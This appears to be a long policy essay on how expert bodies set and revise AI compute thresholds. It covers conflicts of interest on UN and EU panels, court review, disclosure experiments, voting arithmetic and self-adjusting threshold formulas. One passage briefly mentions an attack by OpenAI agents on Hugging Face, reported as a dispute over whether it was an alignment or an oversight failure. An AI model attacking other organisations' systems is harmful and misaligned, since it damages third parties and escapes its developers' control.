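The UN panel sets no thresholds, but governments may rely on its assessments when they revise their thresholds. The panel includes people whom the EU's rules would exclude. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Maximilian Nickel of Meta and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce.

In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke points out that four of the panel's 40 members have their main job at a large American technology company. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls broad agreement that the panel should be independent of such companies, and questions whether it can be. The count may be too low, since members' profiles also mention current posts at Sberbank, a Russian bank, at Multiverse Computing and at an AI services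 firm called Ghamut. Including these would bring the number of members with company jobs to at least seven. But these members can tell their colleagues what working inside a company is like, and they are too few to outvote the rest.

Members of the UN Scientific Panel on AI must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. But the panel's first report, in July 2026, contained no declarations from individual members, an omission that Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticised in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*. The panel's report listed its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amount, form (money or help in kind) or conditions of each contribution. Tucker and colleagues stressed that this was not evidence of capture.

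They compared the panel with three other bodies. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable public database of its experts' interests, and the World Health Organization discloses its own experts' interests before meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) keeps individual disclosures confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Confidentiality may make scientists more candid, particularly about their families' finances, but it is harder to justify if nobody independent sees the forms.

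Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish full declarations of interest and set up a standing committee with rules on recusal. They disclosed that one of them sat on the UN body that proposed the panel and that their laboratory receives grants from the EU and the Wallenberg Foundation. They did not give the grant amounts.

The UN panel's conflict-of-interest rules are unsettled partly because governments could not agree on them. At the IPCC, a meeting of all member governments decides the policy. The resolution that created the UN panel is vague on procedure, so Oweke expects its co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs to write the rules, which would also cover their own interests. Governments would have interests too if they wrote the rules. When the General Assembly appointed the members, Ukraine raised a possible conflict involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital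 Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

The dispute sharpened in September, when Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The allegation comes from one outlet's investigation, and such ties would not by themselves show that anyone's work was biased. A grant from someone who also invested in a developer is generally a weaker tie than a salary from the developer. How much weaker depends on the size of the grant and whether the donor still holds the investment, details that published declarations could settle.

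In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (October 2026), Tucker, Dignum and Ericson again objected to the panel's "structural opacity". Their main complaint was that the panel's first thematic brief treated the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face mostly as a failure to align models, and too little as a failure of corporate oversight. Developers may well prefer the panel's account, but many researchers without company ties share it, so the brief is weak evidence of company influence. Readers could judge that influence better if they knew who drafted the brief and what interests its drafters had declared.

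### The Commission's AI envoy

Two days after announcing the Scientific Panel, the European Commission made Jim Hagemann Snabe an unpaid adviser on industrial AI until the end of March 2027. Snabe chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, which had just lobbied to exempt much industrial AI from the AI Act. He is due to write a report on subjects including frontier AI, according to Politico's *Von der Leyen's AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism* (2026). The Commission found no conflict of interest and said he would step back from roles at Google Cloud's European arm and the American company C3 AI, but it did not mention Siemens.

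Four campaign groups asked the Commission to revoke the appointment. Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2026), in *TI EU and civil society groups call on Commission*, lists the appointee's seats on the boards of Bloom Energy, which supplies power to data centres, and Temasek, an investment fund with holdings across the digital industry. According to Bluewin's *New AI advisor to the EU*, a Commission spokesperson had told reporters in the first days after the appointment that specific precautions would prevent a conflict, but declined to describe them, citing data protection.

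Data protection did not stop the Commission from publishing the Scientific Panel's declarations, which can include the interests of members' parents. Snabe, the chairman of Siemens, has no power over thresholds and presumably knows a lot about using AI in factories. But strict rules for a panel achieve less if the Commission can take advice on the same subjects from someone those rules don't cover.

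### What a court may do about a conflicted expert

EU courts can annul an EU decision over an expert's conflict of interest even if nobody proves that the expert was biased. The leading recent case is *D&A Pharma v Commission and EMA*, which the Court of Justice decided in March 2024.

The French company D&A Pharma applied to sell Hopveus, a drug for alcohol dependence, and the European Medicines Agency's committee advised against it. When the company asked for a re-examination, the committee consulted a group of outside experts and advised against it again. The Commission refused authorisation in July 2020. D&A Pharma challenged the refusal, objecting that some of the experts had ties to rival products. The EU's General Court dismissed the case, but on appeal the Court of Justice set that judgment aside and annulled the refusal.

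EU law requires both subjective impartiality, meaning that nobody handling the matter shows bias or prejudice, and objective impartiality, meaning that the procedure has enough safeguards to rule out legitimate doubt about bias. A company that relies on the objective test must show a legitimate doubt that the safeguards fail to dispel, but it does not have to prove what an expert thought or did.

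The outside experts in this case only advised a committee, which in turn advised the Commission, but a court still annulled the Commission's decision. The Scientific Panel is in a similar position when it advises on whether a model poses systemic risk. If the Commission designated a model on that advice, the model's developer could ask a court to annul the designation on the grounds that a panel member had consulted for a competitor.

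The judgment applies less clearly to a change in the threshold itself. The right to impartial treatment is strongest in individual cases, such as the refusal of one company's application for Hopveus, whereas a threshold applies to every developer. The AI Act also lets the Commission change the threshold without consulting the panel. A developer newly covered by a lower threshold could still sue, particularly if the Commission had relied heavily on a panel opinion.

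The threat of a lawsuit deters some conflicts of interest more than others. A developer has a reason to sue if an expert with ties to its rival, or to a group campaigning against it, helped to produce a stricter rule. If an expert with ties to developers helped to produce a looser rule, developers would have no reason to complain, and members of the public seldom have the right to sue. Courts are therefore less likely to catch conflicts that favor developers, so someone else has to look for them.

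### Excluding experts or managing their conflicts

In a letter to the Commission, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) cited the Hopveus judgment and warned that developers would win court cases if the panel was not objectively impartial. The ICCL also quoted David Michaels, the longest-serving head of the US workplace safety agency: "conflict of interest cannot be managed. It must be eliminated."

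ICCL argues that AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and academic research to influence regulators indirectly, so the Commission cannot manage the resulting conflicts one by one. Michaels' rule also has practical advantages, because nobody has to judge how much a given grant affects a given person, and officials cannot use that judgement to favour experts they agree with.

The letter is less convincing on whether enough experts would remain. ICCL expects the Commission to find excellent, impartial people easily, since the Commission and the member states fund the best academics. But the letter also quotes an American antitrust official, Jonathan Kanter, who had observed that truly neutral academic experts were becoming rarer. If Kanter is right about AI, the strict rule would exclude many of the people the panel needs. ICCL suggests putting experts with conflicts on the Advisory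 Forum instead.

In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies' support for AI research with the tobacco industry's support for health research. They tried to measure how common company money is among computer scientists with permanent or tenure-track posts at four leading North American universities. Among those whose funding they could trace, about 52% had received money from a large technology company. The share rose to about 84% when they included earlier funding, internships and jobs. They did not test whether the money had changed anyone's conclusions.

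Nur Ahmed and two colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. By 2021, companies were also building nearly all the largest models, so an academic who wants to study such a model often needs a company's permission or its computing credits.

If 400 people had the skills to serve on a panel of 60 and the Abdallas' figures applied to them, excluding everyone who has had company funding would leave 192. Excluding everyone with any past tie would leave 64, barely enough to fill the seats even if all of them applied. National quotas would then probably make the panel impossible to fill. European academics may have fewer ties than those at the four universities, so the actual loss could be smaller. It would be greatest in skills such as measuring compute, which people mostly learn at developers.

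People who refuse company money may take it from philanthropists with interests of their own. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has funded much research on AI risks and also led a large investment in Anthropic in 2021. A rule that counted his grants as industry money would exclude many researchers who want stricter regulation from expert bodies, but exempting the grants would overlook a financial link to a developer.

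### A conflict rule that removed academics

In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, barred anyone who held one of the agency's research grants from serving on its advisory committees. He said that members of three committees had received $77 million in such grants over three years, and that people who depended on the agency's money could not give it independent advice.

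Excluding scientists who hold EPA grants has some merit, because a scientist who hopes to renew a grant may hesitate to criticise the agency that pays it. But most EPA grants went to university researchers, and Pruitt's directive did not exclude scientists who worked for companies the agency regulated. It also exempted grant-holders from state, tribal and local governments. Critics accused Pruitt of using a conflict-of-interest rule to replace independent scientists with people friendlier to industry.

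GAO later found that the share of academics had fallen by more than 20 percentage points on some of the EPA's main scientific committees. Other appointment decisions contributed to the fall, and the figures do not prove Pruitt's motive. In 2020 two federal courts ruled against the directive because the EPA had not properly explained it, including why it was abandoning its earlier practice of letting grant-holders serve under the ordinary ethics rules. The EPA dropped the policy that year.

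ICCL and Pruitt treated public funding in opposite ways. ICCL saw the academics whom the Commission funds as the obvious source of impartial experts. Pruitt's reasoning would classify those academics as conflicted, because the Commission also takes the panel's advice. Both have a point, depending on the question. A professor with a Commission grant has little reason to favour a developer but might avoid contradicting the Commission about when a threshold needs revising.

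Drafters could test a conflict-of-interest rule on the list of applicants before adopting it. If a ban on research funding excluded 40 academics and two former company employees, they would have to explain why the academics were the greater danger. Publishing the totals would also make it harder to present a purge as an ethics reform.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosing conflicts of interest is an attractive alternative to excluding experts who have them, because the panel loses no one. But a 2005 experiment by the psychologists Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore found that disclosure has a hidden drawback. Volunteers estimated the value of the coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance, with advice from other volunteers who could examine the jar closely.

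Some of the advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate. Others earned more if it was too high, and in half of those cases the estimators knew this.

| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| A high estimate, undisclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| A high estimate, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure led advisers to raise their figures by another $4. Estimators became more sceptical, going $6.02 below the advice they received, compared with $3.35 when they did not know about the conflict. But the extra $2.67 discount did not make up for the extra $4 of exaggeration, and estimators earned less with disclosure than without it.

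The researchers suggest that advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say, or because they feel that disclosing a conflict has freed them from the duty to be fair. On a panel, a member who had declared a grant from a developer might argue more freely for a higher threshold, and colleagues might not know how much to discount the argument.

Unlike members of an expert panel, the advisers in the coin-jar experiment dealt with strangers over small sums and had no scientific reputation to lose. They also could not refuse the conflict, whereas a professor can turn down a consulting contract. In later experiments by Sunita Sah and Loewenstein, advisers who could avoid the conflict often did so once they knew they would have to disclose it, and gave better advice as a result. Published declarations may therefore do more good before an expert joins a panel than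 during its discussions, but they cannot deter experts from jobs they have already held.

Disclosure works better when combined with limits on what a conflicted expert may do. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, which classifies substances by whether they cause cancer, sometimes invites experts who have important knowledge and a conflict of interest. These experts can contribute what they know, but they cannot chair a meeting, draft text that interprets the cancer data or take part in the final classification.

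A panel revising a threshold could use the same arrangement. An engineer with shares in a developer could answer technical questions on the record, then leave before the other members discussed the threshold. They would lose her help if a new technical problem came up late in the discussion, but they could send her a written question and publish her answer. The arrangement would not suit a panel on which half the members had such ties, because too few people would remain to make the recommendation.

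## Public reasons, published evidence and outside review

When a panel publishes an engineer's written answer, people outside the panel can check it too. A duty to give reasons extends this to the whole decision by requiring the body to publish its evidence, its method, the options it rejected and any dissents, so that people with no stake in the result can look for mistakes. GAO could check the claim behind the 2002 export increase because the President's report had named the manufacturers.

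Writing reasons down can also improve a decision before anyone else reads them, since an argument that sounded fine in a meeting may look weak on paper. But a body can also choose a threshold first and write the reasons afterwards. *Deliberative Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2021) describes a long dispute about this among scholars of American regulation. Some think public comment is largely for show because the decision has already been made, while others think it does inform the rules, even though some groups seldom take part.

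### A reasoned change from 10^25 to 10^26

Suppose an advisory panel recommends raising a threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations. As in the earlier example, 40 models exceed the old threshold and 12 exceed the new one. The panel might publish reasons like these.

| Part | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Aim | Cover the models that fail a named danger test; missing one of them is as bad as covering 20 harmless models |
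| Models that drop out | 28, listed by name, each with its training compute and a note on whether the figure is the developer's or an outside estimate |
| Evidence that they are safe to drop | 22 passed the danger test; nobody has tested the other six |
| Who supplied it | An independent institute tested 12 of the 22, and developers tested their own models in the other ten cases |
| Rejected options | Keeping 10^25, which covers too many harmless models; moving to 5 × 10^25, which would still release all six untested models |
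| Dissents | Nine members wanted to wait for tests of the six |
| What would reverse the advice | Two of the 28 models failing the test |

The last entry follows from the first. If one of the 28 models is dangerous, the change spares 27 harmless models and does as much harm as covering 20 of them would, so it is still worth making. If two are dangerous, it spares 26 and does as much harm as covering 40, so it is not worth making.

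An outside reader could now work out how strong the evidence is. If two of the 28 models were dangerous and the institute had picked its 12 at random, it would have missed both about 32% of the time (16/28 × 15/27). For a reader who also trusts the developers' ten tests, only six models are untested, and the chance that both dangerous ones are among them is about 4% (6/28 × 5/27). Both figures assume that a dangerous model never passes the test. The recommendation is therefore well supported only for readers who trust the developers' tests. Readers could not have worked this out if the panel had reported only that testing found 22 models safe.

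Once the ratio of 20 is on record, the next panel would have to explain any change to it. The aim should also specify a type of risk, because a threshold that suits biological risks could be wrong for cyberattacks. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, agreed with the working group that different AI policies merit different criteria for who they cover.

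Writing full reasons takes time, and the old threshold becomes more outdated while the panel writes them. If a panel had to test all 28 models first, it might never finish before the next generation arrived. It could reasonably publish what it knows instead, admit that six models are untested and say when it will look again.

### What the EU and California have to publish

The Scientific Panel's opinions are public except where trade secrets or the Union's strategic interests are at stake. The panel's regulation doesn't define strategic interests, and it doesn't specify whether the secretariat should withhold a whole opinion or only the sensitive passages. EU law on access to documents generally requires releasing whatever isn't sensitive, so a journalist who asked could probably get a redacted copy.

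Much of what the table above lists would be optional for the panel. The European Commission's regulation does not require it to publish the evidence behind an opinion, the options it rejected or any dissents. The panel's rules of procedure may allow voting by "silence procedure", in which a text normally passes unless someone objects in time, so an opinion could appear to have 60 supporters when some had not read it. The panel could use those rules to require published dissents, but it can adopt rules only on a proposal from the secretariat and with the secretariat's agreement. A qualified alert about a model must give reasons, but the regulation does not require the AI Office to give reasons when it closes one.

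The EU treaties require the Commission, which decides on the EU threshold, to state the reasons for its legal acts. The Commission also normally publishes draft delegated acts for four weeks of public feedback.

The California Department of Technology must review three definitions and advise the legislature, which decides whether to change them. Its form for collecting input had a section for each definition. The department told people that it might share all responses with the public under the senders' names, that they should not include confidential or proprietary information, and that it would review only input sent through the form.

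Once the department publishes the responses, a developer can't tell it one thing on the form and tell the public another. But the department won't learn from these responses how much compute an unreleased model used. The Commission, by contrast, can demand such figures, but might then be unable to publish the reasoning that depends on them.

The department does not appear to have published the responses yet, so it is unclear who sent them and what they asked for. A commentary in Lawfare illustrates concerns they may have raised. Airbnb relies heavily on Qwen, a family of AI models that anyone can download. If the compute used to train the original model counts, Airbnb might technically become a frontier developer by fine-tuning Qwen for customer service. If it doesn't count, companies such as Cursor could build products close to the frontier on downloaded models and fall outside the law.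 The commentary suggests counting all the compute but limiting which companies qualify as frontier developers. The current definition arguably spares Airbnb already, because it refers to the compute that a person "has used, or intends to use".

California's register of agency reports has a column for a link to each report, so the public should be able to read the department's recommendations. However, the law does not require the department to answer the submissions or explain which options it rejected.

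### Disagreement on the UN panel

The UN panel is supposed to document where scientists disagree as well as where they agree. Tucker and colleagues complain that its first report played down disagreement and noted only that "no member endorses every point". Readers can tell from this that the 40 members disagreed, but not what they disagreed about. A government revising a threshold would want to know whether they were divided on how well compute predicts danger or on something unrelated to thresholds.

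Tucker and colleagues want the panel to define consensus and explain how it handles minority views. They want it to report disagreements among members by setting out each position, the basis for it, and how confident the panel is. They also ask for meeting summaries and records of deliberation.

A single agreed text is easier for governments to act on, and a company can't pick out one dissenting paragraph to argue that the science is unsettled. A panel that does publish dissents could reduce that risk by saying how many members held each view, since a dissent by two members out of 40 means something different from a dissent by 18.

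Before the UN created the panel, *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested a design that would have put some disagreement on record. A council of 40 member states could have added dissenting footnotes to the annual report, and could have changed its wording by a two-thirds vote (27 states). Expert working groups would already have released their own reports as preliminary drafts, so readers could have compared what the experts wrote with what governments approved. But the footnotes would have recorded the views of governments, and a body revising a threshold has more use for the scientists' dissents.

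### How publicity changes a debate

Publishing records of deliberation, as Tucker and colleagues propose, might discourage members of expert bodies from voicing disagreement. The best evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, the 19 officials who set American interest rates. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that written transcripts had survived. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and later did the same for new ones. Greenspan had warned that publication would lead to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

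*Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) compares what members said in the four years before the change and the four years after it. Afterwards, members made about 16% fewer statements in policy discussions but spoke for longer and used more numbers, which suggests that they were reading from scripts. Because the economy and much else had also changed, the paper also checks whether newer members reacted more than experienced ones, since people still making their reputations should care more about a future audience. It uses software to sort the members' words into 40 topics.

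The meetings had two main parts, and publicity affected them differently. In the first, members reported on the economy after weeks of preparation. After the change, the number of figures a newcomer quoted rose by about four more than it did for a colleague with 20 more years at the Federal Reserve, a difference of about half the earlier average of 8.3. Newcomers also covered a wider range of topics. In the second, Greenspan proposed a policy and the others responded. Here newcomers made fewer statements, asked fewer questions, covered fewer topics and were less likely to voice disagreement with him.

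To find out which effect mattered more, Hansen and colleagues measured whose topics other members later took up, using a method similar to how search engines rank web pages. Newcomers became more influential, including on what Greenspan talked about at the next meeting. The researchers found no such pattern when they repeated the main tests with a false date of October 1990. They conclude that the gain from better preparation was probably larger than the loss from conformity, but they do not claim that interest-rate decisions improved. Members might also take up a colleague's topic without learning anything true about it.

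Every member of the EU's Scientific Panel was new in June 2026, so publicity might affect them strongly, for better and for worse. A developer could also read a transcript to see who had argued for a low threshold, which might worry a member who hopes to work for that company. The same transcript would help outsiders notice a member who always took one company's side. Delaying publication by five years would weaken both effects, and the transcript would probably come out too late for anyone to correct the decision.

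The Bank of England's interest-rate committee debates freely on the first day of its meetings, and members read out prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the Bank compromised by committing to publish only the second day's transcripts, after a delay of eight years. Hansen and colleagues think this keeps most of the benefit, because members have already done their thinking by the second day. A panel revising a threshold could keep its discussion private and publish a short written opinion from each member with the recommendation. If members wrote a first version before they heard the rapporteur's proposal, they would be less likely to defer to it.

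### Evidence that is dangerous to publish

A panel might want to keep a threshold at 10^25 operations because a model trained with 3 × 10^25 gave testers real help with a biological weapon. Publishing the questions and the model's answers could help people who want to build such a weapon. If the panel publishes nothing, developers and the public have to take its word. Secrecy can help either side, because a developer can claim that its reassuring results are trade secrets, an official can claim that a danger is classified, and outsiders find both claims equally hard to check.

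One partial answer is to let outside reviewers with security clearance read everything and publish a verdict on whether the evidence supports the conclusion. A US federal advisory board on biosecurity did something like this with bird flu research. In December 2011, it recommended that two journals leave out the methods from papers on how the virus could spread between mammals. Three months later, after reading revised versions, the board backed publication of both papers, unanimously for one and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. People who had not read the papers could at least see that the second decision was disputed. For AI, few people are suitable reviewers, and many of them will have worked with developers. A body that chooses its own reviewers may also pick people likely to agree with it.

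Officials can often publish more of a redacted decision than they expect. In the invented decision above, the panel would need to keep the content of the danger test secret but could still publish every number in the table. It might also withhold the name of a downloadable model that had failed, because malicious users would learn which model to download. Readers could still check whether the conclusion followed from the results, but not whether the test was a good one.

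The panel could also seal the full evidence and release it later. To show that nobody had altered it, the panel could publish a digital fingerprint when it seals the file. This is a short code calculated from the file's contents, and it changes if anyone edits them. Delayed release works better for trade secrets than for information about weapons. The exact compute behind a two-year-old model is probably of little use to a competitor, but instructions for making a pathogen don't become safer with age. Such evidence may never be suitable for release, in which case the next panel's cleared members should at least be able to read it.

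### Who takes part in consultations

Publishing a draft does little good if only the regulated companies have time to read it. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, counted who contacted the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about 90 rules on toxic air pollution issued between 1994 and 2009. For each rule, the EPA had to find the cleanest plants in an industry and set a numerical limit based on their performance. Like a body revising an AI threshold, it needed facts that the companies held.

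| | Industry | Public-interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts before the EPA proposed a rule (average per rule) | 84 | 0.7 |
| Share of comments on the proposal | 81% | 4% |
| Share of rules on which they commented | 100% | 48% |

Companies exchanged about 86 more written messages per rule with the EPA in response to its formal requests for information. One company official described leading a nine-month effort to write a 300-page draft regulation and send it to the EPA before the agency had really started work. By the time the agency publishes a proposal, it has made the main choices. If it then changes the proposal fundamentally, it has to consult again, so it has a reason to accept small technical corrections and reject larger objections.

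On average, the EPA made 13 changes to each rule after the comments, and 83% of them weakened the rule. Rules with more industry comments also had more weakening changes. This is weaker evidence of capture than it may seem, because the researchers could not tell large changes from small ones and assumed that industry was behind every weakening change. Their coders also disagreed a good deal on some of the measures. The EPA may have proposed strict rules because it expected to have to weaken them, and some of the companies' corrections were presumably right. An EPA official quoted in the study said that staff who relied on textbooks would write ridiculous rules, because they did not fully understand what they were regulating.

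The comments on these rules may also have been unusually skewed towards business. In Jason and Susan Yackee's earlier study of 40 rules at four agencies, business submitted 57% of comments. AI thresholds attract more attention from journalists, academics and campaigners than emission limits for boat factories do, so the imbalance in comments on them could be even smaller.

Contacts before a proposal are the harder problem, because outsiders usually can't see them. Wagner and colleagues could count the EPA's only because the agency recorded them without being legally required to. Since January 2025, managers at the European Commission have had to publish their meetings with lobbyists, but the technical staff below them, who might do most of the work on a threshold, do not have to. A body could log every contact with a developer from the day it starts work on a revision and publish the log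 with its draft.

California has tried to prevent informal input by promising to review only submissions made through its form. If the department keeps this promise, nobody can hold repeated private conversations with it, but it also can't call an engineer to ask what an unclear submission means. Publishing a log of such calls would let it ask while keeping the answers public.

### What courts can review

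A court can check whether a body followed the required procedure, looked at the relevant evidence and gave reasons that support its conclusion, but it will seldom decide what the threshold should be. In a 1983 case about car safety, the US Supreme Court required agencies to examine the relevant data and connect the facts they find to the choice they make. A court later struck down OSHA's 1989 update of its chemical limits because the agency had not met a similar requirement to justify them.

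In another case the same year, the Supreme Court said that judges should defer most to an agency when it makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Judges can't rerun a danger test, and if two competent experts disagree about one, a judge has no good way to choose between them. Legislators also gave the decision to the agency, not the court. In the invented example, a court might object if the panel's reasons ignored the six untested models, particularly if someone had pointed them out during the consultation. It probably wouldn't rule that missing one dangerous model is as bad as covering 30 harmless ones instead of 20.

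In complex technical matters, EU courts similarly check for "manifest" errors and adequate reasons. In the best-known case, Pfizer challenged an EU ban on the use of its antibiotic in animal feed, which the EU had imposed although its scientific committee had found no immediate risk to public health. Pfizer lost in 2002, but the court said that an institution that disregards its experts' opinion must give reasons of at least a comparable scientific level. The Commission would probably have to meet that standard if it asked the Scientific Panel about a new threshold and then rejected the advice. Because the Commission doesn't have to consult the panel on thresholds, the ruling also gives it a reason not to.

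EU courts also accept shorter reasons for general rules, such as a threshold, than for decisions about one company. A description of the general situation and the aims can be enough. The Commission could therefore satisfy a court with much less than the table of reasons above. Anyone who wants the full table will have to get it through political pressure or the panel's own practice.

Most rules never reach a judgment. Wagner, in *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings*, found that courts had reviewed only 8% (about seven) of the same 90 air-pollution rules, which casts doubt on the common belief that courts protect the public from capture. The threat of a lawsuit affects many more rules, but it may favour industry. Wagner, Barnes and Peters argue that an agency sees each detailed technical comment as a possible ground for a lawsuit, so it tends to make concessions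 in proportion to the number of comments, most of which come from companies.

Courts have even less to review in California, because the legislature does not have to justify a new threshold to a judge as an agency would. Legislators, their committee staff and outside readers will have to notice any weakness in the Department of Technology's argument for a change before the vote.

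## Voting rules, default formulas and other limits on discretion

The number of votes needed for a change determines how much a small group of like-minded members can achieve. On a 60-member panel deciding whether to raise a threshold, twelve members might always vote the same way, perhaps because they share an outlook or a past employer. The table gives the chance that the increase would pass if it needed a simple majority (31 votes) or two-thirds (40 votes).

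| How members vote | 31 votes needed | 40 votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| All 60 are equally likely to vote yes or no | 45% | 0.7% |
| 12 always vote yes, the other 48 are at even odds | 94% | 16% |
| All 60 have a 75% chance of voting yes | over 99% | 95% |
| 12 always vote no, the other 48 have a 75% chance of voting yes | 96% | 12% |

These are exact binomial probabilities. In the second row, a bloc that needs a simple majority has to pick up 19 of the other 48 votes:

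P(X ≥ 19) = Σ C(48, k) / 2⁴⁸, summed from k = 19 to 48, which is 0.944.

If the panel requires 40 votes, the bloc has to find 28 supporters among the other 48, and the probability falls to 0.156. (The first figure in the table is below 50% because a 30–30 tie, which happens about one time in ten, leaves the threshold where it was.)

Under a simple majority, a fifth of the members can almost guarantee an increase when the other members are evenly divided. A two-thirds rule usually stops them, but anyone who wants to prevent a change would prefer that rule. In the last two rows, where most members favour the increase, the two-thirds rule lets 12 opponents cut its chances from 95% to 12%.

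The calculation assumes that everybody votes and that nobody outside the bloc influences anyone else. Clear evidence would move the 48 members outside the bloc away from even odds and make the bloc less important, while deference would make it more important. Even three members who always vote yes raise the chance of a simple majority from 45% to 60%. On the EU's Scientific Panel, three people may see a developer's confidential data, and some of their colleagues would probably follow their lead.

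The Scientific Panel, which only advises, needs a simple majority to issue an alert about a specific model. The European Commission's regulation leaves voting on other opinions, including any on thresholds, to the panel's rules of procedure. If those rules required a two-thirds majority for an opinion on thresholds, 21 members could stop the panel from publicly recommending a revision.

### Why leaving the number alone is not neutral

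If a vote to revise a threshold fails, the threshold stays the same while models continue to change. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) illustrates the low end of that range with a model that takes 10,000 advanced chips to train in 2022 and about 1,000 two years later. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, a capability that took 10^25 operations at the end of 2023, when EU legislators agreed on their threshold, would take about 4 × 10^23 by the end of 2026.

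As training runs grow, more models exceed a given compute threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 operations in April 2025 and two above 10^26. By the end of 2028, they expect 165 models above 10^25 (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (90% interval 45 to 148). They assume that the total compute used for AI grows about fourfold a year and that developers divide it between large and small models much as they did from 2017 to 2023.

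Some of these models will never reach the European market, so the law won't cover all 165. But the count may be too low, because the database behind the forecast includes only notable models. If the Commission's model-evaluation unit still had 36 staff in 2028 and the law covered all 165 models, each person would be responsible for four or five models.

Both trends give companies an interest in when a panel revises the threshold. A company with a capable model at 5 × 10^24 operations gains from every year the panel does not lower the threshold, while a company with a harmless model at 2 × 10^25 loses from every year the panel does not raise it. Either may want to influence the panel, but the first company gets the outcome it wants if the panel does nothing.

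Pressure for delay is hard to criticise because a request for more analysis is often reasonable. EU law required the Commission to set criteria for identifying endocrine disruptors, chemicals that interfere with hormones, by December 2013. The Commission had to do this by delegated act, the instrument it would also use to change the AI threshold. Chemical companies pressed for a study of the economic effects first. The Commission began one and missed the deadline. Sweden sued and won in December 2015, but the first criteria did not follow until September 2017.

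Sweden could win its case because the law set a deadline. The AI Act sets none for revising the threshold, and LexisNexis notes that the Commission can decide when to adopt such measures if the law gives no date. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that the Commission also lowered the priority of the criteria for designating individual models in an internal document. Clear criteria would make it easier to deal with a dangerous model below the threshold, so postponing them makes an outdated threshold matter more. These reports don't show that a developer asked for the postponement.

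### A formula that applies by default

A legislature can prevent this kind of delay by making the threshold change every year according to a formula, unless the revising body publishes reasons for choosing another number. The US Congress adopted a formula for the law that requires companies to notify the government before a large merger. It had set the main threshold at $15 million in 1976 and left it there for more than 20 years. It then raised the figure to $50 million from 2001 and ordered yearly adjustments from 2005 in line with gross national product. By 2025 the threshold was $126.4 million.

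Gross national product is a good input because no merging company can do much to change it. But a formula preserves any mistake in the starting figure. Thomas Wollmann, one of the economists who wrote the patent study, found in 2019 that after the 2001 increase, investigations of the newly exempt mergers almost stopped and more of these mergers were between competitors. Every later adjustment started from that higher figure.

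Anyone drafting a formula for AI would first have to decide what it should track. The table starts from 10^25 operations at the end of 2023 and applies four possible formulas for three years. The first two use the range in *The Closing Window*, and the other two use the four- to fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Kumar and Manning report.

| What the formula tracks | Assumed change per year | Threshold at the end of 2026 |
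|---|---|---|
| The compute needed for a fixed capability | Falls by a factor of 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| The compute needed for a fixed capability | Falls by a factor of 60 | 4.6 × 10^19 |
| The size of training runs | Grows by a factor of 4 | 6.4 × 10^26 |
| The size of training runs | Grows by a factor of 5 | 1.3 × 10^27 |

The second result is far too low for a legal threshold, since one advanced chip could do that much computing in a day or two. The result depends heavily on a rate that researchers can't agree on. Choosing the first formula rather than the third changes the threshold by a factor of about 1,700, while the increase debated in these examples, from 10^25 to 10^26, is a factor of ten. A developer who could no longer influence the yearly vote would therefore have a strong reason to influence the people who write the formula.

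*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, recommends a compute threshold that moves with the frontier to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. It gives the reason that the compute needed for a fixed level of capability becomes harder and harder to track. A moving threshold would also keep the regulator's workload stable. Kumar and Manning estimate that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year until 2028.

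The drawback of setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run is that a competitor's larger run can exempt a model without making it any safer. If the largest run took 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 and would cover a model trained with 10^26. If a competitor then trained a model with 3 × 10^27, the threshold would rise to 3 × 10^26 and no longer cover the first model.

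A formula of this kind also needs compute figures that developers hold. Erben and colleagues write that, among the makers of reasoning models, only the Chinese company DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training. Much of their guidance is based on limited data and informal conversations with employees of AI companies. The formula would make influence over the vote less valuable, but the body would still depend on the industry for these figures.

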